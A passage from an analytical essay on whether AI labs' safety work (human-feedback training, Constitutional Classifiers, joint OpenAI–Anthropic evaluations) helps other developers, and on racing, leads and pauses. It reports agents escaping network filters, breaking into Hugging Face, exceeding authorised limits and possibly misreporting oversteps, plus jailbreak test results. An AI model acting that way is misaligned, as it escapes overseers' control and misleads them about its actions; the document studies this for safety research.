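Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff nevertheless proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about an exemption, specifically for agreements to slow or coordinate new releases (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed one, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history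 of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures, the same concern that motivates the publication test.

### What the labs offered to share in 2026

In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety more than any agreement to slow down. It doesn't mention a commitment to exchange alignment methods. The year's clearest example of a lab sharing its methods is still Claude's constitution, though Anthropic shared the text without the full training process.

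The labs have been more willing to let selected outsiders examine their work. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside frontier companies. According to Holland & Knight, their access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices would be similar to what employees have. Sam Altman backed the idea.

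Embedded evaluators could check a lab's reasons for withholding a method, which outsiders currently have to take on trust, though this wouldn't give other developers the method itself. If a lab says that a training method is too dangerous to release, an evaluator could read the method, find out whether the lab has offered it to other developers in confidence, and see whether the product team is already using it. This would help people outside the company only if the evaluator's contract allowed them to publish what they found.

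## Would other developers use it?

Publishing a method lets other developers use it, but they may not. In the worked example, the published training method had an other-lab value of 0.011 because labs B and C both adopted it. If C ignores the paper, the value falls to 0.008, and if B ignores it too, the value falls to zero. A researcher who expects a paper to make the whole industry safer is therefore predicting that engineers and managers at other companies will choose to use the method.

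### Why a published method may go unused

The most obvious obstacle is a high safety tax, which a lab in a close race may be unwilling to pay.

A paper can also omit something the method needs. The agent project might depend on thousands of records of real customers' jobs, which the lab can't share, or on one engineer's sense of which settings keep the training stable. The method may also work on only one family of models, because it relies on the lab's instruction format or on internal features that other models lack.

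Finally, rivals may not think they have the problem. A lab whose leaders don't believe an AI could scheme against its developers won't accept even a small alignment tax to prevent it. This obstacle is likely to be worst for the work alignment researchers care about most, because that work deals with failures customers haven't seen yet.

### Three checks

The first check is to add up the tax another developer would face: the one-off cost of training, the extra cost of each job, any delay to the release and any loss of performance, including harmless requests that the model now refuses.

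Suppose the new training makes the agent more cautious, so that it finishes 78% of its jobs instead of 80%, but also cuts oversteps from 5% of jobs to 1%. If a finished job is worth $1 to the customer, they lose an average of 2 cents per job and avoid four oversteps in every hundred jobs. They come out ahead if an overstep costs them more than 50 cents. In that case the tax is negative, and rivals will want the method anyway. But if the damage falls on somebody else, such as the owner of a website that the agent overloads, the customer has no reason to pay to prevent it, and a rival will see only the drop in finished jobs.

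The tax may also differ between labs. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company with better staff has some slack to use for safety. He said that using it this way can attract more such staff, because many of Anthropic's best people are there to do that. If he is right, a tax measured at Anthropic will understate the tax at a lab whose staff joined for other reasons.

The second check is to run the method on another developer's model. The researcher can start with another company's open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. They give the paper and code to an engineer who didn't work on the project and note every question the engineer has to ask, because each one points to something missing from the publication. If overstepping falls from 6% to 2% on one company's model but only from 6% to 5% on another's, the method probably suits some models much better than others. Nobody outside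 a closed lab can retrain its best model, so the check gives only indirect evidence about closed models.

For the third check, the researcher predicts which lab is likely to adopt the work first, why, and by what date. One such prediction is "Lab B will train its agent this way by next summer, because its banking customers have started asking for overstep rates." If lab B hasn't done so by the end of that summer, the researcher should lower their estimate of the work's value at other labs. "Responsible developers will want this" can't be tested this way because it doesn't name a developer.

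### How human feedback spread

RLHF, the method of training on human preferences described at the start, is the clearest case of alignment work that other developers adopted.

Before collecting any preferences, engineers usually train the language model to imitate good answers written by people. The second model, which learns the preferences, is called the reward model. It gives each answer a score r, so that the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A one-point gap means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap about 88%. Finally, the engineers use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually add a penalty to stop the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model makes this process practical because it can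 score far more answers than people could read.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, tells its early history and defends his part in it. He writes that he considered using simulated feedback in 2017, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human judgements would be more convincing. A team under Geoffrey Irving had applied the method to language models by 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

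At DeepMind, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI, also used human feedback to train its first assistants. The method therefore spread partly because its inventors changed jobs, and it is hard to say how far it would have spread through the published papers alone.

Still, it passes the breadth tests easily. OpenAI published it, it worked on several companies' models, and other labs could still have used it if OpenAI had lost. Its safety tax was probably negative, since it made models more useful. Karnofsky calls it a great example of getting a lot of safety for a small tax, but only for those who think human feedback is good, and he declines to argue about whether it is.

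### The dispute over whether it helped

Christiano mainly argues that researchers have to build the basic solution before they can work productively on harder problems. Before 2017, he says, most machine-learning researchers thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper flaws. Once it worked, people could study those flaws in a real system. Several more ambitious proposals reuse parts of the method, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He also thinks a field that avoided everything useful would never learn the engineering it needs.

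He also thinks the work did little harm by speeding up AI. In a footnote, he makes what he calls a wild guess that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not in the top ten, and that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In a comment on the post, Christiano adds that others would very likely have built the same thing. His example is John Schulman, who already specialised in reinforcement learning and whose team made ChatGPT.

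Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed. He argued that human feedback was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as another $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that the chat format and free access mattered more, and that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money did several times more harm than average AI investment because more of it went towards AGI, and that ChatGPT might also have made the race worse. In Gan's scenario, a month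 of delay was worth about two percentage points of risk, but that figure was for the final stretch before very powerful AI, and a month lost in 2022 might not matter as much.

The evidence on how much human feedback added is weak. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, as an example of a product trained without human feedback, but he was relying on another writer's guess about how Sydney was trained. Ngo repeats the example in *What just happened?* without that caveat. He also cites the small InstructGPT model that raters preferred to a much larger GPT-3, because he believes the larger model had already had the kind of supervised training that Christiano thought would have been enough. If the larger model was the ordinary GPT-3, the comparison shows that the whole training process helped, but not which stage was responsible.

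Ngo's larger criticism is that human feedback mainly advanced capabilities, whatever its inventors intended. He notes that Christiano's theory stressed the safety of imitating people, but the papers added reinforcement learning because it performed better. He says people at all three leading labs defended building large language models as safer than relying on reinforcement learning, then added reinforcement learning to them. He also says human feedback was supposed to be the first step towards more advanced supervision methods, which mostly never arrived. Anthropic instead replaced more and more of the human judgement with AI judgement.

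That last criticism is the most damaging, because Christiano's defence depends on the later steps. But it is a little too sweeping, since OpenAI attempted one of those steps in its weak-to-strong research, with mixed results. Christiano himself says the most compelling argument against the work's impact begins with the fact that most follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3.

Neither man doubts that every major lab adopted the method. They disagree about how much safer it made anyone's systems (Δs in the earlier formula) and how much it sped up the field (the pace effect). We can't infer either from adoption. Before joining Anthropic, Karnofsky suggested a test in his Cold Takes essay *What AI companies can do today to help*, which was to ask whether a company could justify a supposedly public-spirited decision by the desire for commercial success alone. A company could plainly justify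 using human feedback that way. He wrote that getting models to behave as users intend can be necessary to sell them but not enough to address the risks that worry him.

To count a popular method as safety work, a researcher needs evidence about failures that neither customers nor raters would notice. Christiano accepts that human feedback can produce behaviour that looks fine but isn't. For the agent project, the lab could compare the agent's account of a job with a log of the files it opened. If the new training reduces the oversteps that the agent reports but not the ones in the log, rivals may still adopt it, and everybody will know less about when their agents overstep.

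### Constitutional Classifiers and their cost

A safety measure that customers don't want for its own sake is a harder test of whether other developers will adopt safety work. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden subjects, separate from the document that describes Claude's character. Claude uses the list to write many example questions and answers, and engineers train the classifiers on those.

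Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype and an update that uses less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version. In the table below, a universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question in the test.

| Version | Computing cost | Refusals | Tests against attackers |
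|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Too high for practical use | Too many harmless requests | 183 people spent over 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak |
| Update, February 2025 | 23.7% more than the unguarded model | 0.38 percentage points more on real traffic | Success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Later version, January 2026 | One-fortieth of a heavier classifier that Anthropic used as its baseline | 0.05% of real traffic | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours |

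The protection isn't complete. In a week-long public trial in February 2025, four of the 339 people who attacked the system got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The fortyfold saving in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is relative to another of Anthropic's own designs, so it can't be applied to the 23.7% figure. The two refusal figures also measure different things. The first is a statistically insignificant increase over the unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the second is a rate. Taken at face value, they mean about 3,800 and 500 refusals per million requests. Cunningham and colleagues say the first version's costs had limited its use in real products, so the improvement probably mattered commercially.

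Karnofsky has this process in mind when he talks about exporting safety. He told 80,000 Hours that it took a good deal of effort to make the classifiers work at all, and more to make them cheap enough for other companies to adopt easily, but he didn't name a company that had adopted them. OpenAI already had safety filters outside its models in 2025, but labs with the same worry can build similar filters independently. Better evidence of adoption would be a rival crediting the method or reporting that it had trained its own classifiers the same way.

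A rival couldn't simply copy the finished system, because the later version includes linear probes. These are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and each developer would have to train them on its own model. The list of subjects and the method for making examples should transfer more easily.

Few customers will pay extra for a chatbot that refuses to help a terrorist, but fear of a disaster or a lawsuit might persuade a first adopter, as might a regulator. Anthropic's reason was a company policy that required adequate safeguards before it released more dangerous models, so a rival with a similar policy is a more plausible first adopter than one without.

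### What happened when two labs swapped tests

The best public evidence on moving alignment tools between labs comes from joint testing by OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2025. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models so the other could run its tests.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested four OpenAI models. They mainly used an agent built on Claude, which held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another copy of Claude scored the results. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with serious crimes, and every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. Anthropic has since released a public auditing tool called Petri.

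In the other direction, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at obeying their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks. On tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

The tests worked fairly well across companies. OpenAI called them straightforward to run but asked for more shared software and common standards. However, Anthropic's tools couldn't handle o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, and Anthropic had to drop tests that needed to read a model's private reasoning. OpenAI left out some tests of developer instructions because the two companies' systems arrange those instructions differently.

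There was also a less visible problem, which is that an imported test can make a rival's model look safer than it is. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had already used to defeat particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had designed the prompts to defeat Claude.

None of this shows that a training method would transfer, because neither company retrained the other's models. Testing a model usually requires only a paying customer's access, but retraining it requires the owner's cooperation. The agent project's 1,000 trial tasks are therefore likely to reach other labs sooner than the method that improves the scores.

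The findings also may not have changed much. OpenAI said that they broadly matched its existing priorities and that GPT-5, released before the reports came out, had already improved on several of the problems. OpenAI might have made those improvements without the findings.

### What if one developer refuses?

Karnofsky's optimism about adoption comes partly from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare. When it began funding this work, many campaigners were trying to convert people to veganism or hoping for a ban on factory farming. Lewis Bollard, who was hired to run the programme, favoured pressing companies one at a time to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Small protests were often enough, and once a few companies had pledged, others followed quickly. Karnofsky considers it the most successful programme Open Philanthropy had run.

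He says it worked because the change was cheap for the companies and helped the animals more than trivially. He estimates adherence to the pledges at around half, perhaps more, which he considers pretty good. A researcher who hears that a rival has promised to adopt a safety method might give that promise similar odds of being kept until someone has checked.

He doesn't think AI companies will respond in quite the same way, because they are larger and better able to ignore a protest. He therefore expects more of the work to be inventing measures that are cheap enough to ask for. Once those exist, pressure might come through the press and through staff who prefer a responsible employer. Wiblin, his interviewer, doubted that this would work on every company, because xAI seemed to be hiring as before even after the press widely covered its chatbot Grok's recent episode of calling itself Hitler.

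One sceptic of the comparison makes a more basic objection. If one food company buys cage-free eggs for a few months, some hens live better whatever its competitors do. But if one developer of powerful AI refuses a safety measure, or drops it for a few months, it might cause the catastrophe all the others were trying to prevent.

Whether one refusal really undoes the gain depends on how the danger works. Suppose a measure raises each adopter's s by 0.1, and that A and B adopt it while C, the most careless of the three labs in the worked example, refuses:

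| What decides the outcome | Gain if A and B adopt | Gain if all three adopt |
|---|---|---|
| One lab builds the decisive systems | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| All three labs' systems must go well | 0.048 | 0.09 |
| Only the least safe lab matters | 0 | 0.10 |

The objection is fully correct only in the last row. Misuse is closest to that case, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every chatbot until one agrees. Accidents with ordinary agents are closer to the opposite case, because B's customers are safer even if C's are not.

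Karnofsky replies that good behaviour by most of the industry is usually enough. Criminals ignore rules that bind the police, he says, yet most places still have law and order because the police and their allies have far more resources. Similarly, AI systems from the careful companies could detect and obstruct a dangerous one. He admits that this depends on the careless companies being behind, and that if they are level or ahead, "we do have a problem". His argument also assumes that defenders can respond in time, and he and Wiblin both treat biological weapons as the most likely exception.

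That exception covers much of what Constitutional Classifiers are for. Persuading a second careful lab to use them would protect that lab's users from very little, and a determined attacker could still use another lab's model. The lab whose adoption matters most is the least inclined to adopt them, and may do so only if a law requires it. Karnofsky thinks the risk from AI can't become truly low unless governments make every company follow the same rules.

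## Does the value depend on one firm staying ahead?

Karnofsky's comparison with law and order holds only while the careless AI companies are behind the careful ones. Many plans for making AI safer rely on a similar assumption, often unstated. In the lead test, researchers trace how their work should lower risk, mark every step that depends on their firm being ahead, and ask what is left without those steps.

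### How to run the test

The researcher writes the chain from the work to lower risk as a list of single events, then notes beside each one how far forward the firm has to be. For the agent project, when the company keeps the method to itself, the list might look like this:

| Step | Position the firm needs |
|---|---|
| The agent oversteps its limits less often | Any |
| Customers have fewer accidents | Any |
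| More customers buy the agent, which pays for chips and staff | Competitive |
| Rivals see that reliability sells and work on their own agents | Near the front |
| Officials ask the firm what a safe agent looks like | Near the front |
| The firm builds the decisive systems before anyone else | First |
| It stops to make them safe while rivals are still catching up | First, by longer than the stop |

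Crossing out the last two steps leaves fewer accidents, some pressure on rivals and some influence on officials. The extra revenue adds no safety value without those steps, because money for chips doesn't lower risk by itself. In the worked example, crossing them out removed 71% of the unpublished reliability project's value.

People tend to make mistakes by treating several steps as one. The claim "Our success makes AI go better" depends on at least four events, and one of them is usually a decision that the firm's leaders haven't made yet. A colleague who doubts the project is the best person to find the events that the claim leaves out.

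The final step also depends on the length of the lead. If the firm wants to spend six months making its systems safe, its closest rival must be more than six months behind. The top position in Epoch AI's index changes often, which is a reason to doubt that any firm has such a lead.

### First, or only near the front?

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that his company should care about "winning the race, being competitive, being on the frontier, keeping up with others". Winning the race is a very different aim from keeping up with others.

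A firm only has to keep up with the leader to produce most of the benefits he describes. Rivals will believe that a safety measure is affordable if a serious competitor sells products with it. Good engineers will join a company whose models are slightly behind the best. A government will listen to evidence about a dangerous ability from the second- or third-placed lab, which probably saw that ability within months of the leader.

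Anthropic made its original case for having frontier models in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that a safety lab needs access to them because some safety problems appear only in large models. This argument doesn't require other labs' models to be worse.

A researcher can test whether the value of their work depends on their firm leading by imagining that the firm always stays exactly six months behind the leader. Any value that remains requires only that the firm be near the front. In the table above, everything remains except the last two steps.

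But a firm that aims to be a close second still has to raise nearly as much money as the leader, hire from the same pool and release models on a similar schedule, and it may end up in first place by accident. One commenter on *What just happened?* argued that even an imaginary "Petrov Labs", which refused to race commercially, would have to match the frontier's capabilities to have any effect on safety. If so, it would also add to the pressure on other labs. A project that needs only a near-frontier position therefore passes the lead test but may still do harm by speeding up the field.

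### The case for backing one developer

People who want a particular firm to win have a better argument than "we are the good guys", and Karnofsky sets out much of it. He argues that the race will continue whether or not careful people take part. If so, the remaining questions are who will be ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive and what they will do with the time they have.

In the hopeful scenario he described to 80,000 Hours, AI first reaches roughly human level. These systems may be somewhat misaligned, but they don't all seek power, and developers can get useful work out of them with fairly simple precautions. The developers then put many copies to work on alignment, risk assessment and other safety technology before anyone builds superintelligence. Even a few months of this could amount to "millions of person-years" of research. A leader with a one-year lead could take those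 months and still finish first, but one with a rival only a week behind would find it hard to take them.

On this view, the firm should save its lead and use it late. In a footnote, Ngo quotes Carl Shulman, an early writer on AI risk, who argues that a pause will have far more impact later and that a voluntary pause now could use up the opportunity. Ngo is sceptical of such arguments. In Gan's model, three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only about three months at full speed. That is why timing might matter so much, though the result follows from the model's assumptions.

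In the meantime, the leading firm can set norms, attract talent and inform governments, though a firm in second place could do most of this too.

As the earlier algebra showed, the lead itself has value only if the firm is safer than those that lose ground, and less careful rivals or a faster field could cancel that value out. So the case needs four conditions:

1. The firm is safer than the firms it would displace.
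2. It would spend a lead on safety instead of using it to get further ahead.
3. Rivals wouldn't respond to falling behind by cutting corners.
4. The work does more to put the firm ahead than to speed up the whole field.

Whether the first condition holds depends largely on the second. Someone who says their company is much more likely to handle powerful AI well is mostly predicting what the company will do when stopping would mean giving up a lot.

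### Is the firm safer, and would it spend its lead?

In the worked example, the favoured lab's chance of a good outcome had to be above 0.46 for its extra market share to help, and nobody can measure that chance. The best available evidence is what companies have done when caution meant giving something up.

Anthropic's best-known sacrifice was delaying the release of Claude in 2022. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company had trained the first version by that spring and chose to use it for safety research first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November and became the market leader. Ngo, who criticises Anthropic for much else, credits it for the delay.

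Holding Claude back in 2022 is good evidence that Anthropic was careful, but it is awkward for anyone who wants the company to lead. A commenter on *What just happened?* suggested that if Anthropic had released first, the commenter's grandmother would now be using Claude, and the company would have more influence over politicians and the public. Another commenter wished it had gone first for that reason. If a careful firm's lead is so valuable, holding Claude back may have been a mistake, unless the pace of the field mattered more in 2022 than who was ahead.

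But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document containing its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the danger of its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

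This is the favoured-developer argument turned into company policy. Its defenders can say that it is honest, because a firm that stops while level with a careless rival may let that rival win. But the company's willingness to stop now depends on its being ahead. The top models have been close to level since the autumn, so Anthropic could go a long time without a significant lead. A researcher who has "and then we would pause" in their chain should note that this step requires the company to have such a lead.

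Several months later, both leading companies did stop some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

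OpenAI paused work again in September. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government sites. Reuters then relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

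These pauses count against the view that no lab will ever stop, and they weaken the claim that only a lab with a comfortable lead can. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run, and in November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on one ranking of commercial tasks. Any competitive setback was too small to move the company out of the top group.

They are weaker evidence that a lab would use a long lead for safety. The companies were repairing containment and training after something had visibly gone wrong, and the August pauses lasted weeks. Karnofsky describes a harder case, in which a misaligned AI's best strategy may be to behave perfectly while people give it more and more responsibility. He thinks developers would then be unlikely to have convincing evidence of the problem. A firm in that situation would have to give up its lead without an incident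 to explain why, and no lab has done that yet.

The pauses also give no clear reason to favour one developer. OpenAI made the broadest pause, even though many safety researchers left the company because they distrusted it. That may only mean that it had the most alarming incidents. Either way, reputation alone would have been a poor guide to which company would pause.

### Would rivals cut corners?

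In the worked example, raising lab A's chance of winning by five percentage points increased the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.0075. That gain would vanish if labs B and C reacted by taking slightly less care and each one's chance of a good outcome fell by about 0.012. So it matters how people behave when a competitor pulls ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put the question to online volunteers. They paired participants and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time:

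- Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.
- Unsafe also paid more at once: 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for playing Safe.
- After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.
- The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who were level shared them.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, someone who played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

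The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held up. People facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than people facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict how they played. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did play Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the signs of the regression results agree with it.)

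The result that interests people who study AI races came from exploring the data afterwards. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. For a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position, the odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

Even this result is weaker than it looks. In the preregistered analysis, which allowed each pair to have its own general level of risk-taking, the effect fell to about 1.3 times the odds and narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger effect may just reflect some pairs being more reckless than others.

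The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe, and this was only just significant in one version of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. The effect of position is hard to interpret because players could get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than their rival, so being ahead partly reflects a tendency to take risks.

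Two features of the game also limit what we can learn from it about AI companies. The setback hit only players who won or tied, so someone who expected to lose had little reason to be careful, whereas a catastrophe could hurt every lab. Players could also gain speed only by taking risks, so nobody could pull ahead by building something safer, as the company in the agent project does. The experiment tentatively supports the idea that recklessness spreads among competitors, but it doesn't test how rivals respond to a better and safer product.

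Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate whichever simple strategy earns most. When the maximum risk was 10%, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it was to start Safe and then copy. These results assumed strong pressure to imitate success, and the version that best fitted the volunteers' behaviour needed much more randomness. Still, the model suggests that a leader's restraint can spread if reckless firms expect to bear the losses from their own accidents.

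The labs in Gan's model respond less strongly than the third condition requires. All three start by using 50% of their computing power for capability research. If one cuts this almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35% because they face less competition. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three labs made the same cut. A cut by one lab alone provides 27% of the benefit of a rule that covers every lab.

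Amodei seems to have reached a similar view. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but it can't do the other two without its competitors. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

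If a careful firm's lead were enough to keep the world safe, its chief executive would have less need to ask rivals to slow down. Anthropic's supporters can fairly reply that its size is the reason anyone responded, but that influence comes from being near the front.

The first joint result came later in September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Gan points out that it doesn't address how fast labs develop AI, so each still gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, even if audits pushed every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would raise their capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

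### Does the work widen the lead or speed up the field?

A firm can get ahead by taking customers and staff from its rivals or by moving faster. The difference matters because moving faster adds danger of its own.

In Gan's model, if three labs are level, one of them would have to finish roughly three months before the others to raise its chance of winning by five percentage points, the gain assumed in the worked example. If it did this purely by speeding up, its haste would add about two percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. In the worked example, the better chance of winning was worth less than one point. The two sets of numbers come from different invented scenarios, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a firm would have to be much safer than its rivals to justify a lead gained in this way.

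Reliability work may do better, because some of its revenue comes at competitors' expense. A researcher can check whether customers are switching from a rival's agent, in which case the work mostly shifts revenue between labs. If they are buying an AI agent for the first time, or investors cite the product when they fund the whole industry, the work probably speeds up every lab.

The historical evidence is not encouraging. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that Anthropic's case overlooks how Amodei's earlier racing for OpenAI played a big part in creating the problem he now says he is solving by racing for Anthropic.

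According to Ngo, Amodei pushed to build larger language models at OpenAI, from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, arguing in large part that alignment research needed stronger models. Ngo says Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, and understands that he was also trying to extend OpenAI's lead over China. Ngo adds that before leaving, Amodei released the paper on scaling laws, which alerted many academic researchers to the possibility of AGI.

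The knowledge behind the lead then spread to competitors, partly because researchers changed labs. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* on Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't say so, but he told his new colleagues that they needed to do better, and in 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model. Amodei and others left OpenAI soon afterwards to found Anthropic, so work meant to keep one careful lab ahead had helped bring three labs to the frontier.

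Gan estimates that extra competitors might shorten the dangerous period but make catastrophe more likely. Two racing labs would take about 28 months to get through the period, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Three would take 18 months, with a probability of 75%, and four would take under 15 months, with a probability of 81%. These figures assume that another lab adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each new lab also brings its own danger, labs may race less hard, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises with the number of labs.

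Ngo's history is incomplete, and much of it rests on his own memory and other people's books. He has already withdrawn one accusation about the scaling paper. He also rejects the strongest version of the charge, the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models. He thinks she underrates how quickly computing was getting cheaper. The disagreement is therefore about how much sooner the race began and how much fiercer it became.

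### Replies to Ngo

One commenter objected that Ngo was attacking a position few people held. The commenter said the researchers Ngo criticises accepted that speeding up AI was bad in itself but thought other benefits outweighed the harm. To show that they were wrong by their own standards, Ngo would have to estimate both the harm and the benefits. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably judge what would have happened otherwise, so he wants the community to treat such arguments as rationalisations unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly criticising their own employer. The commenter thought this rule would exclude too many good plans.

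Another commenter took a position between them. Anthropic's founders, the commenter wrote, may have made a reasonable bet that their later good deeds would outweigh the harm of advancing capabilities, but this aim was very different from the alignment community's original one of advancing alignment faster than capabilities. The commenter suggested that if the founders and their staff had stayed away from capabilities work, there might now be many more independent safety groups. The commenter saw "an amber flag" in the change from "we will make AI safer" to "we will make sure the right people have it".

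A simple reply also survives Ngo's objection. Even if Amodei helped to start the race, it exists now, and his past responsibility doesn't determine whether Anthropic should leave it. But the history does affect how far to trust the next prediction of the same kind. People have already argued that OpenAI, as a safety-minded lab, should get ahead and use its position well, and within a few years several of them had left to compete with it.

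Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who compared some alignment work to weapons targeting, wrote under Ngo's post that he doesn't see his own work mainly as a way to help Anthropic win. He added that speeding up a preferred AI developer is very unlikely to be the best option for someone trying to improve the world. He would rather they work at an independent evaluator, a government institute or a lab's safety team.

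Marks checks his motives by asking how he would feel if his research were published. If he would like every developer to have it, he takes that as good reason to think he isn't doing it mainly for Anthropic's advantage. But he says he publishes less than he used to, and that this may be a bad sign. Some of the work is routine, and some involves the company's private training methods. Some also makes the models more valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or who worry about speeding up competitors.

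## Running the tests on four real projects

A researcher who didn't want an answer as uncomfortable as Marks's could easily avoid one. They could decide which test matters after seeing which ones their project passes, or give answers so vague that no later event could prove them wrong. Running the four tests together in this way makes both harder:

1. Decide what counts as a pass before looking at the project.
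2. Write down each answer along with the fact that would change it.
3. Ask someone with no stake in the lab to answer separately.
4. Return to the answers on a date set in advance.

### Setting the criteria first

The best evidence for fixing criteria in advance comes from research on hiring. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three psychology experiments in which people assessed imaginary job applicants. In one, each participant read about an applicant for police chief. Some read about a streetwise applicant, who was tough and had worked in rough neighbourhoods but had little formal education. Others read about an educated applicant, who had administrative skills but less street experience. The applicant was a man called Michael for some participants and a woman called Michelle for others.

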